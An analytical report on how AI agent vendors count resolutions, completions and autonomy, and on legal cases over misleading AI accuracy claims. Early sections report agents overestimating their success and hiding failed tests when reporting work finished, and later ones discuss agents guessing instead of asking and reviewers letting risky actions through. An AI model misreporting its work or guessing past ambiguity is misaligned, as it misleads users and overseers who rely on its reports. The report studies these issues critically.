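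Difficulty alone doesn't explain why agents overestimate their success on hard tasks, because an agent that couldn't tell good code from bad could still be right on average by stating a 35% chance of success for every task. But the overestimates don't require a commercial motive either. An estimate of 73% would have been slightly too low on the easier tasks in MarketBench, so a model whose estimates suit ordinary work will overstate its chances on harder work. A vendor that sells the agent for hard work is still responsible for checking whether the agent's estimates are accurate on that work.

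In a small comparison on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini were overconfident about both sets of solutions, but only GPT rated its own solutions higher. GPT rated its own at 74% and Gemini's at 51%, while Gemini rated its own at 72% and GPT's at 91%. If agents had learned to promote their maker's product, both models might be expected to favor their own code.

The differences between models from the same company are harder to explain by a deliberate policy. OpenAI has the same interest in selling GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, yet their escalation thresholds are 38 points apart. GPT-5-nano asks for help unless it has about a 91% chance of being right, while GPT-5-mini acts readily even though it tends to underestimate its accuracy. A company that tuned its models to seem confident would presumably have made them more alike. Weaker commercial pressure, such as through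 user ratings, could still have affected some models more than others. The experiment can't rule that out because it included no versions of the models trained without that pressure.

False reports of finished work are different, because difficulty is a poor excuse for omitting a failed test that is in the transcript. The gap between 65.2% and 4.6% shows that a developer can produce models that mostly disclose such failures. It doesn't show that revenue caused the higher rate, since training on human preferences could have the same effect. But once a vendor has measured the rate and knows how to lower it, selling an agent that still hides its failures is a commercial decision.

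## Do completion, resolution and autonomy rates reward fewer interruptions?

Completion, resolution and autonomy rates mostly do reward fewer interruptions. A vendor that charges for each resolved customer conversation usually earns nothing when its agent hands the customer to a person, but it can collect its fee when the agent gives a wrong answer and the customer leaves without complaining. Vendors of programming agents advertise how long their agents work alone or how rarely they stop, and either figure looks worse when an agent asks a question. An agent that stops to ask typically scores no better on completion rate than one that fails.

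### What Fin counts as a resolution

Fin is a customer-service agent that answers customers on behalf of other businesses. Its maker, formerly called Intercom and now also called Fin, charges those businesses $0.99 for each conversation the agent resolves. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after the agent's last answer without asking for more help. For businesses that run the agent on another company's help desk, the company counts 24 hours of silence as an assumed resolution.

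Intercom's own software counts the resolutions, and the resolution rate is the share of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement. A business can look up every conversation it paid for. If a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, so it loses money on errors that customers notice and report there. But the rate also counts a conversation as a success when the customer believed a wrong answer or gave up. Intercom confirms that the business pays when someone is frustrated with an answer and just leaves, although it doesn't pay if Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.

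Under the terms, there is also no charge if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. In the case of the two blue jackets, the customer's business pays nothing if Fin asks which one to refund and the customer leaves, but $0.99 if Fin picks one, says the refund is on its way and the customer leaves. The rule is reasonable, because charging for unanswered questions would reward pointless ones.

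Fin's pricing is harder to defend when an employee of the business steps in. If Fin has already answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help, the business pays, even if the employee stepped in because the answer was wrong. If Fin has replied that it doesn't have an answer, the business pays nothing. The employee may do the same work in both cases, but the vendor earns a fee only in the first.

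A Fin customer posting as bosbeest complained about this rule in the forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (2025). The customer's company makes photography equipment for theme parks and museums, and Fin resolved about 12% of its conversations. Staff often saw Fin leading stressed users through useless steps. They could correct Fin immediately and pay, or wait for the user to ask for a person. During a server outage, the company paid about a dollar for each user it told about the problem.

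According to bosbeest, Intercom said the rule protects it against businesses that might step in after every right answer to avoid the fee. That is a real risk, although another customer in the thread suggested Intercom could watch for accounts with unusually many interventions. An Intercom engineer agreed that stepping in should count as good judgment and passed the complaint on. The current terms still include the rule.

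Fin's vendor charges for some handovers. A business can write a "Procedure", a set of instructions that ends by passing the customer to a person, and it pays $0.99 when Fin carries the Procedure out. Handovers that Fin makes by default, or under the business's general escalation rules, are free. The vendor therefore has a financial reason to avoid handovers that depend on Fin recognizing trouble, but not those the business planned as Procedures.

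### A thousand conversations

Suppose a business receives 1,000 conversations. A cautious agent resolves 600 and hands over the other 400. A bolder agent resolves the same 600, hands over 200 immediately and answers the remaining 200, getting half of them wrong. Of the 100 misinformed customers, 40 ask for a person and 60 never reply. The last column of the table adds an agent that resolves the same 600, answers only the 100 extra conversations it will get right and hands over the rest.

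| | Cautious agent | Bolder agent | Agent with perfect judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers helped by the agent | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Customers who reach a person | 400 | 240 | 300 |
| Misinformed customers who leave | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Resolutions under Fin's terms | 600 | 760 | 700 |
| Resolution rate | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Fees at $0.99 each | $594.00 | $752.40 | $693.00 |

The bolder agent helps 100 more people, so part of its higher rate is real. But $59.40 of its fees comes from customers it misled, and its vendor would lose that money if the agent had perfect judgment. Improving the agent would be profitable only if the improvement won or kept enough business to replace those fees.

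The vendor's incentive can be written as a formula. Let p be the agent's chance of being right and s the share of misinformed customers who leave silently. The average fee from answering is

$0.99 × (p + (1 − p) × s),

compared with nothing for an ordinary handover. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.6, an answer earns $0.79 on average. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong earns $0.59. If computing costs and future business didn't matter, the vendor would do best with an escalation threshold of zero. Accuracy still pays, but a right answer earns only $0.40 more than a wrong one, because the vendor already collects the fee for most of its errors.

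Whether the business benefits from the bolder agent depends on what the errors cost, which the 76% resolution rate doesn't measure. Suppose each conversation that reaches a person costs $6 in staff time. The bolder agent avoids 160 of these, saving $960, and adds $158.40 in fees, so the business is $801.60 better off before counting the cost of errors. It therefore comes out ahead only if the 60 silent failures cost it less than $13.36 each on average. If the wrong answers were about opening hours, the bolder agent is probably worth it. If each one loses a customer worth $100, the business is over $5,000 worse off.

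Much depends on what a customer's silence means, and the 60% here is invented. Outlearn, a vendor that uses a narrower definition, recounted 29,003 of its own conversations and found that its agent had closed 45.9% without a person. Counting every customer who left without asking for more would raise the rate to as much as 94.3%, though Outlearn acknowledges that some of those 14,042 customers were certainly not satisfied. Outlearn has an interest in making its competitors' definitions look loose, but the recount still shows how much a published rate can depend on the definition. Even the narrower count doesn't establish that the agent's answers were right.

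Counting only confirmed resolutions would undercount successes, because many satisfied people never say that their problem was solved. Two customers in the forum thread put their confirmed rates at close to 30%, and a vendor paid only for those resolutions would do much of its work unpaid.

Confirming a resolution may also have become less convenient. Sher's *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, an earlier version of the terms, lists two buttons, "That helped" and "Get more help". The current terms mention only typed replies, and bosbeest reports hearing from Intercom's support staff that the company was phasing the buttons out. Without them, some customers who would have confirmed or complained with one click may say nothing, and Intercom charges in both cases.

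### How other vendors count

Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, has a stricter rule for billing. After 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, a language model evaluates from the conversation whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified" resolutions, but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained" resolutions.

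Until May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate included only verified resolutions. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), it now also includes contained ones, so it counts conversations that failed the company's own check. Suppose the check catches 40 of the 60 silent failures in the example. Zendesk would charge for 720 resolutions, but its reported rate would be 76%, up from 72% under the old definition.

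Zendesk warned customers that their rates might rise, and its dashboard shows the two kinds of resolution separately, so a careful buyer can adjust for the change. The company presents the new rate as a fuller measure of the work its agents handle. It also recalculated up to two years of past results under the new definitions, but a manager who compares the new dashboard with an old printed report could mistake a rise caused by the new definitions for better performance.

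In a product announcement, Zendesk describes its charges as "independently confirmed by a dedicated AI evaluation model." The evaluation is separate from the agent, but Zendesk still runs it. A check based only on the text of a conversation can also miss factual errors. The Air Canada chatbot's reply to Jake Moffatt was clear and complete but misstated the airline's policy, and a model given only the exchange might well have passed it.

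Salesforce charges $2 when its Help Agent resolves a conversation. It tells buyers that there is no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy," but its counting rule doesn't guarantee that. *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the rule as explained by Prasad Raje, the executive responsible for the product. A conversation counts as resolved if it has at least two turns of messages, receives no explicitly negative final feedback, and ends without a handover. A conversation that ends in a handover still counts if the customer's final feedback is explicitly positive. Two hours of silence in a chat, or ten minutes on the phone, can therefore count as a resolution.

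Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied, "we have no visibility into why or what they do next." If a business disputes a charge, Salesforce can provide transcripts to verify that it applied the rule correctly, but that wouldn't settle whether the agent's answer was right. The rule, as Raje described it, also doesn't require the agent's last message to be an answer, so a longer chat might count as resolved if the customer abandons it after the agent asks a clarifying question.

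Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for large brands, negotiates its definitions with each client. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives no price and says escalated cases are free "in most cases."

| Vendor | When a silent customer counts as a billable success | Price per resolution | If a person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | After any answer | $0.99 | Free, unless the handover is part of a Procedure or the employee steps in unasked |
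| Zendesk | After 72 hours, if a language model approves | Available from sales staff | Free |
| Salesforce Help Agent | After two hours in chat or ten minutes by phone | $2 | Free, unless final feedback is positive |
| Sierra | Depends on the contract | Not public | Usually free |

Sierra argues that paying for outcomes aligns the vendor's interests with the client's. It criticizes charging for each employee's software license. A vendor paid that way earns money from licenses nobody uses, and it loses sales if its agents do so well that the client needs fewer staff. Sierra is right that outcome pricing removes this conflict and puts the cost of visible failures on the vendor. But outcome pricing does not address failures that the contract counts as successes, although a client with enough bargaining power can insist on a narrower definition of success or on terms that claw back fees.

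Charging for every conversation would remove the reward for guessing. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* includes such a plan, at $2 per conversation regardless of the result. On the thousand conversations above, a vendor would earn $2,000 from either agent, whereas at $2 per resolution it would earn $1,200 from the cautious agent and $1,520 from the bolder one. But a vendor paid for every conversation has less reason to resolve them. Salesforce also sells credits that work out at 10 cents for a standard action, such as looking up an order. Under that plan, the vendor earns more when the agent takes more actions before handing over.

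When Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin in September 2026, it advertised an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin. It claims 70% for its own agent, based on 4.3 million inquiries to its help site. Unless both rates are counted the same way, the six-point difference is weak evidence of which agent is better.

Some customers want to know whether people contact support again after they stop replying. In May 2026, one asked Fin to *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, pointing out that even someone who confirms an answer may later find it was wrong. Fin's forum now marks the request "Released". In August, another customer asked, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*? Someone who gets a wrong answer in chat may telephone the next day, but Intercom promises to deduct the charge only if they return to the same conversation.

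### Advice to offer fewer handovers

Fin tells businesses that escalating too often to a person is a common mistake. It warns that broad escalation instructions make escalations spike and the resolution rate drop, because most customers accept when offered a person, even if the agent could have solved the problem. It advises businesses to write escalation rules for "the narrowest situation where a person is genuinely required."

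This advice could be sound, since businesses don't want their agents to send away customers they could help. But a vendor paid per resolution would recommend the same thing even if the advice were bad. Testing it would require following the customers who would have taken the offer and checking whether they got a right answer without it.

The vendor has also built a model to decide when the agent should escalate to a human. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) reports accuracy above 98% and a higher resolution rate. Yarullin warns that the agent may flood support teams with needless escalations or leave users stuck without human help. A higher resolution rate is good if it comes from eliminating needless escalations, but the rate also rises when stuck users give up, so it can't show that the model avoided both problems.

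### What a completion rate leaves out

A completion rate, or pass rate, is the share of tasks that an agent finishes successfully. A benchmark's designers decide what counts as success and usually check for it automatically. In a live product, the vendor decides, and may count a task as successful just because the agent reports finishing it.

Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 programming tasks. Agent A warns its user about 25 of its 30 failures, while agent B reports that all 100 tasks are done. Both have a pass rate of 70%, but only five failures are hidden among the 75 tasks that agent A reports as done. Agent B's user has to check all 100 tasks to find the 30 that failed, which would take almost 17 hours at ten minutes per check. If neither user checks the tasks reported as done, agent B's user will accept 30 hidden failures and agent A's user will accept five.

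The same gap affects a well-known measure of the length of tasks an agent can handle. Anthropic cites an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The estimate doesn't show how many of the failures come with a warning, which a buyer would also want to know.

Newer tests are stricter about what counts as finished. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the programming company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them (accept them into the project). This penalizes code that passes every automatic check but is still unfit to merge, for instance because it is needlessly complicated or damages something the checks don't cover. The grade alone doesn't distinguish an agent that submits bad code with a warning from one that calls it finished.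 To do that, a test must also score the agent's reports or questions, as HiL-Bench does for questions.

### How long an agent works alone

Autonomy rates measure how much an agent does without a person. Vendors choose whether to count minutes, approvals or interventions, and whose interventions to count. The second choice matters for figures such as the misleading non-intervention rate that Presto published for its drive-through ordering system.

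Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measures turn length, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, but that describes only the longest one in a thousand turns. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. By mid-February, the longest turns had become somewhat shorter again.

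Asking the user a question ends the turn, so it lowers the measured turn length. If an agent works for 20 minutes, asks which database to use, and then works for another 25 minutes, it records two short turns. If it guesses instead, it records one 45-minute turn, even if it picks the wrong database. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy and notes that a faster model would also have shorter turns.

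The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suggests that more trusting users, more ambitious tasks and a better product all contributed. Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It sells the product, so it benefits if users accept that conclusion. The evidence is only suggestive, because METR's five hours measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent can safely run, and Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

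The study also tracked how often users let Claude Code act without approving each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. This measures users' trust, whether or not it is justified. People who had bad experiences probably quit long before their 750th session, so some of the difference may reflect who stayed. Some may also come from users who disliked manual approval, the default at the time, and turned it off.

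Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous and urges other developers to do the same. It admits that the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment. Still, a company that cared only about long turns would have little reason to train its agent to ask questions, or to publish these findings.

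### Fewer interruptions as a selling point

Cursor advertises fewer interruptions more directly. Its Auto-review feature has a second model judge some of the agent's actions before they run, so that the user doesn't have to. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. For comparison, they say some business customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked.

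The 7% is a share of chats and the 40% is a share of actions, so the comparison is weak. If 40% of actions were blocked at random, a chat with five actions would have a 92% chance of at least one block. Measured in the same unit, the improvement could therefore be larger than the gap between the two figures. But the 40% comes from a few customers that Cursor selected, and a block doesn't always interrupt the user, because the agent can often find another way to proceed.

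Gomes and McPeak don't report how many risky actions the reviewer lets through. A reviewer that approved everything would cut interruptions to zero, so buyers need that number to know whether 7% is an achievement.

### People who approve everything stop reading

The vendors reasonably reply that constant questions make oversight worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Gomes and McPeak make the same point. Both companies were promoting features that remove prompts, so they had a reason to emphasize the problem.

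A 93% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic later found that testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many requests, which is better evidence because it measures what people missed.

Asking users to approve fewer actions can make oversight stronger, but only if they still see enough of the dangerous ones. Suppose a user who has to approve every action catches 30% of the dangerous ones. A filter removes most prompts but shows the user 80% of the dangerous actions, and with fewer prompts to read, the user catches 70% of those. That stops 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of dangerous actions, nearly twice as many as before. If the filter showed the user only 40% of the dangerous actions, the total would fall to 28%, slightly worse than asking every time.

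Claude Code's users seem to have changed how they supervise it as they gained experience. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced ones in about 9%, even though the experienced users approved far more actions automatically. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps in advance to watching and stepping in. The higher rate could also mean that experienced users set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, and to focus instead on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

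Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review it before release. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, watching an agent may be a poorer substitute for approving its actions. Customer-service agents are even harder to supervise by watching, because the customer often can't tell that an answer is wrong. An employee who can tell may, under Fin's terms, cost the business $0.99 by stepping in.

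The evidence on fatigue also concerns requests for permission. A tired user can click "approve" without reading, but has to think about the jackets to answer "Which of the two blue jackets?" Fatigue is a good reason to remove routine approvals, but a much weaker reason for an agent to stop asking about things only the user knows.

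## What has happened to firms that published misleading accuracy or autonomy figures?

US authorities have mostly made such firms correct their claims without fining them. They did this with Presto Automation (a drive-through ordering system), Workado (a detector of AI-written text), Pieces Technologies (software for hospitals) and Tesla. The founder of a fifth firm, the shopping app Nate, faces criminal charges.

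### What makes a claim illegal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices in the US. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim deceived anyone, and it presumes that explicit claims are material. If reasonable buyers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline.

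The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It gives the example of drug advertisements aimed at doctors. A vendor selling to hospitals could therefore argue that its buyers know more about error rates than ordinary shoppers do.

An advertiser can break the law by making a claim that turns out to be true. The FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and the cost of gathering it. Suppose a vendor advertises that its agent handles 90% of refunds correctly but has never measured this. If a later audit finds a rate of 91%, the vendor has still broken the rule, although the FTC may decide that the case isn't worth pursuing.

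The FTC is slower to act against claims about products that are cheap, easy to judge and frequently bought, because sellers who want repeat customers have little reason to lie about them. Sellers' incentive to be honest is weaker when an agent's work is a credence good, whose errors buyers may never notice.

Securities law protects a company's investors, not its customers. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act forbids raising money from investors through false or misleading statements about material facts, and a company can violate it through negligence alone. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act covers knowing or reckless deception. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both against private startups as well as listed companies. A restaurant that bought a disappointing ordering system gets nothing from such a case, though it may learn what the vendor knew.

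### Presto's "non-intervention" rate

Presto's product, Presto Voice, took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto settled the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) without admitting or denying the findings.

In November 2021, Presto agreed to go public by merging with a listed shell company. From then until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech technology from another firm, Hi Auto, which Presto described in its filings as "our technology." In investor presentations, Presto reported an "automated order completion" rate of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants. It didn't disclose that Hi Auto had provided this figure or that Presto hadn't verified it.

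Presto began installing units with its own technology in September 2022. The software converted a customer's speech into text and displayed it to remote workers, mainly in the Philippines and India. A worker had to enter every order, and the system then read a confirmation back to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing at a few locations in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

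Presto nevertheless claimed in five registration statements, filed between October 2022 and May 2023, that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. In January 2023 it told investors that the "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%. The rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If staff stepped in on 4 of every 100 orders, Presto would report a rate of 96%, however many orders needed help from off-site workers. If their interventions were also counted, the rate would be zero for the first version and at most 30% for the second.

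The claim may have been too high even by Presto's own figures. In December 2023 the company disclosed that its non-intervention rate averaged 85% across the restaurants using its own technology and reached 95% at only some of them.

In October 2022, a Presto executive told colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was telling investors about accuracy above 95% without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work." Several other senior executives raised similar concerns. But Presto had no established process for reviewing its filings, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy.

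Presto corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. It first disclosed the off-site workers in October 2023. In November it reported that more than 70% of orders needed their help. In December it explained that this figure came from the few locations testing the newer version, and that workers handled 100% of orders at locations with the original version. An analyst who covered Presto's shares had understood the published rates to account for any human help, and learned from the November filing that they did not.

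The merger raised about $55.5 million from investors, of which Presto received about $49.8 million, and the company raised another $9.5 million in May 2023. The misleading figures can't account for all of this money, because investors were also buying into a business that sold tablets to restaurants. The SEC ordered Presto not to violate the law again but imposed no civil penalty. In its summary of the case, the SEC (2025) credited the company's cooperation and remedial efforts, and the order indicates that it also considered Presto's financial condition. Nasdaq had already moved to delist Presto's shares.

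### Nate's automation rate

Nate promised that its app would complete purchases at any online shop with one tap, a task that vendors now sell agents to do. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC separately accused its founder, Albert Saniger, of lying to investors about how much of the work the software did. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the accusations remain unproven.

According to the complaint by the SEC (2025), an investor asked in February 2020 about the app's failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved." Saniger replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% for the app's target users and the most important shops. He excluded problems such as rejected credit cards and out-of-stock items. The SEC alleges that contract workers were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the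 automation rate was "essentially zero."

Trying the app didn't reveal this. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure the purchases went through. It also alleges that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. A trial is one of the few ways a buyer can check a vendor's claims, but it is a poor test if the vendor knows which tasks belong to the trial.

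In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger also hid the automation rate inside the company by restricting access to the dashboard that showed it and telling employees to keep it secret. White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* describes a further allegation that he had the contractors remove any mention of Nate from their social media accounts.

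Nate raised over $42 million, and Saniger sold about $3 million of his own shares. In June 2022 the news site The Information questioned whether the app really used AI. Nate then failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, leaving its investors with almost nothing. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In the civil case, the SEC wants him to pay penalties, give up his gains and accept a ban on running public companies.

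*The First Real Test* (2026), a guide to the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes it as the first of its kind to proceed toward trial instead of settling. The guide lists the next conference in the criminal case for November 5, 2026. A verdict would test the government's legal theory, which few courts have examined because other cases have settled with no admission of wrongdoing.

### Two accuracy figures

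Workado and Pieces advertised high accuracy rather than high autonomy. Neither case concerned an agent, but agent vendors publish the same kind of figure.

Workado advertised that its detector could tell AI-written text from human writing with over 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the detector's model could classify only academic writing well, but customers submitted marketing text. On AI-written text that wasn't academic, it was right about 53% of the time.

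The FTC alleged that Workado didn't build or train the model, which came from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, according to CyberScoop. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* adds that the FTC said Workado never tested whether the detector was as accurate on the text its customers typically submitted. Workado therefore lacked a reasonable basis for the claim, whatever the true figure was. An agent vendor would run the same risk if it quoted a score on programming tasks to sell an agent for customer service.

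The FTC voted 3–0 to approve the final order. Workado may not make accuracy claims about its detectors without reliable evidence, and it must tell eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The order generally lasts 20 years. None of the nine provisions the FTC had proposed required Workado to pay anything.

Pieces sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General's office said its investigation had found that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

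Pieces denied any wrongdoing and complained that the state's announcement misrepresented their agreement. The evidence against its figures is weaker than in the Workado case, where the FTC could cite a test result. But a severe error rate of 1 per 100,000 is also very hard to support. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Assuming the rate is per summary, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

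The agreement required Pieces to explain its performance figures more clearly and to warn customers how its products could cause harm, but it included no financial penalty. About a week before the announcement, Pieces had reported raising $25 million, and its prominent investors included two health systems. Nothing in the case shows that they invested because of the hallucination rates.

### Tesla's product names

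The case against Tesla was mainly about product names, which implied a level of autonomy without giving a figure that buyers could check. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, objected to Tesla's marketing of driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* dates the DMV's accusations to November 2023 and quotes the department's position that the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements ran "and cannot now."

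In December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of the terms was misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license permanently on hold and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot." In February 2026, the DMV confirmed that Tesla had done enough to keep its licenses in force (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

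Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing and kept "Full Self-Driving" but clarified that the driver must supervise. In January, Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the US and Canada. Electrek argues that this steered owners toward Full Self-Driving, which Tesla was moving from an $8,000 purchase to a $99 monthly subscription. If so, complying with the DMV may have helped Tesla's sales, though the threat to its California sales did get Tesla to drop a name it had used for years.

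### What the claims left out

Firms that made autonomy claims hid their reliance on human workers, while those that made accuracy claims hid how they had arrived at the figure, or whether they had tested the product on their customers' work at all.

| Company | What the claim left out | Who relied on it | How the authorities or public learned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto | Off-site workers | Investors | SEC investigation |
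| Nate | Contract workers | Investors | News report |
| Workado | Poor results on ordinary text | Customers | FTC investigation and testing |
| Pieces | A clear account of how it measured errors | Hospitals | State investigation |
| Tesla | The driver's duty to supervise | Car buyers | State action over its advertising |

Hidden workers can make a product more reliable for the people who use it. One Presto executive wrote in 2022 that accuracy was "not a major concern" with people involved. Drive-through customers may well have received the right meals, and Nate users the right shoes. Investors were worse off because they thought they were buying software that could handle more orders at little extra cost, but each additional order needed more labor. A business that buys an agent could face a similar problem if the hidden workers became too expensive and the vendor had to raise prices or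 remove them.

With the other three companies, the risk fell on customers and the people who depended on those customers. Someone could wrongly trust a detector's result, a doctor could rely on an invented detail in a patient's record, and a driver could stop watching the road. The authorities didn't need to prove that anyone was harmed in these ways, and their cases don't show how often it happened.

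Presto's executives and, according to the allegations, Nate's founder had access to the true figures long before the public did. Customers may have complained to the authorities in some of the cases, but the published accounts don't credit customers with discovering the problem in any of them. In Presto's and Nate's cases, the evidence was in internal messages and dashboards that buyers couldn't see.

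### Sanctions were small beside the money raised

Presto paid no penalty for its misleading statements, although the company and its merger partner raised $65 million while Presto was making them. Other AI cases have ended with modest fines. Quinn Emanuel reports that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 over claims about AI they allegedly didn't have.

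A sanction deters a vendor only if it is large enough to offset the chance of not getting caught. If a false figure would bring in $10 million in profit and the chance of getting caught is 10%, a vendor that cares only about money will publish it unless it expects to lose more than $100 million if caught. None of the settled AI cases came close to that, but the truck maker Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay the SEC $125 million over misleading claims about its technology.

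Besides any fines, companies under investigation pay lawyers and may lose customers. Nate failed to raise more money after one news report. Executives can also go to prison. The former head of Kubient, an advertising technology firm, allegedly fabricated results for an AI product, pleaded guilty in a criminal case, and was sentenced to a year and a day. These consequences depend on somebody exposing the claim, so they do little to deter a vendor that expects its figures to go unchecked.

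### Would a published counting rule protect a vendor?

Presto hid what its rate counted, whereas Fin's published definition counts a customer's silence after an answer as a resolution. The five cases don't settle whether a rate with a published definition could still be deceptive. The FTC's position that small print may not correct a misleading headline would count against a vendor that advertises a 76% resolution rate and explains on a separate help page that some of those customers may have given up. In the vendor's favor, its customers are businesses, and the FTC would ask how a reasonable business buyer understands "resolution".

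Presto's statements were false or misleading about basic facts, and the government alleges the same of Nate. That made both firms easier to pursue than a vendor with a debatable definition would be, so the evidence does not justify calling every generous metric fraud.

Five cases also can't show how common the practice is. Authorities choose which firms to investigate, and misleading figures that nobody examines never become cases. Accurate figures don't become cases either, so the share of misleading claims among these firms can't be used to estimate the share among vendors in general. For that, researchers would need to pick vendors at random and compare their published figures with the logs behind them.

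## When does a design that conveys false certainty break consumer law?

The closest precedent for an agent that sounds too sure is the FTC's case against Credit Karma, which runs a website and app where members follow their credit scores and see ads for other companies' financial products. From February 2018 to April 2021, Credit Karma told members that they were "pre-approved" for certain credit cards. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), the card companies had not approved these members in advance, and for many of the offers they rejected almost a third of applicants. Applying also triggered a credit check, which often lowered the scores of applicants who were then rejected.

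### How clicks became evidence of knowledge

Credit Karma ran A/B tests in which some members saw the term "pre-approved" and others saw a claim that they had "excellent" odds of approval. More people clicked on "pre-approved." The FTC redacted the size of the increase from the published complaint.

An internal document attributed the increase in clicks to the "certainty" that the phrase gave members. Without that document, the increase would have proved little about what members believed, since a phrase can attract more clicks just by being shorter or more familiar. In its training materials, Credit Karma also warned support staff to expect questions from people who couldn't understand how a pre-approved application had failed. One support employee conceded to a customer, "If all you have is a good chance then we should call it that." On this evidence, the company knew why the wording attracted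 clicks and that it misled people.

The FTC didn't need to show this, because an honest mistake can also be deceptive. But the tests helped show that the claim was material, since people acted on it. Knowledge also affects what the agency can recover. After a case before the agency itself, section 19 of the FTC Act lets a court order refunds for deception only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

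Credit Karma did tell some members that approval wasn't guaranteed. One email added, below the "Apply now" button, that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card. The FTC alleged that this figure was false too. If card companies refused 32% of applicants, the true approval rate was 68%, 22 percentage points lower than the email stated.

Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million. The FTC made the order final in January 2023 and sent more than $2.5 million to consumers in October 2024. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, Credit Karma may not state anyone's odds of approval without a reasonable basis, and for five years it must keep records of its A/B tests, surveys and other user research on the subject. Both terms would matter to an agent vendor under a similar order. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning.

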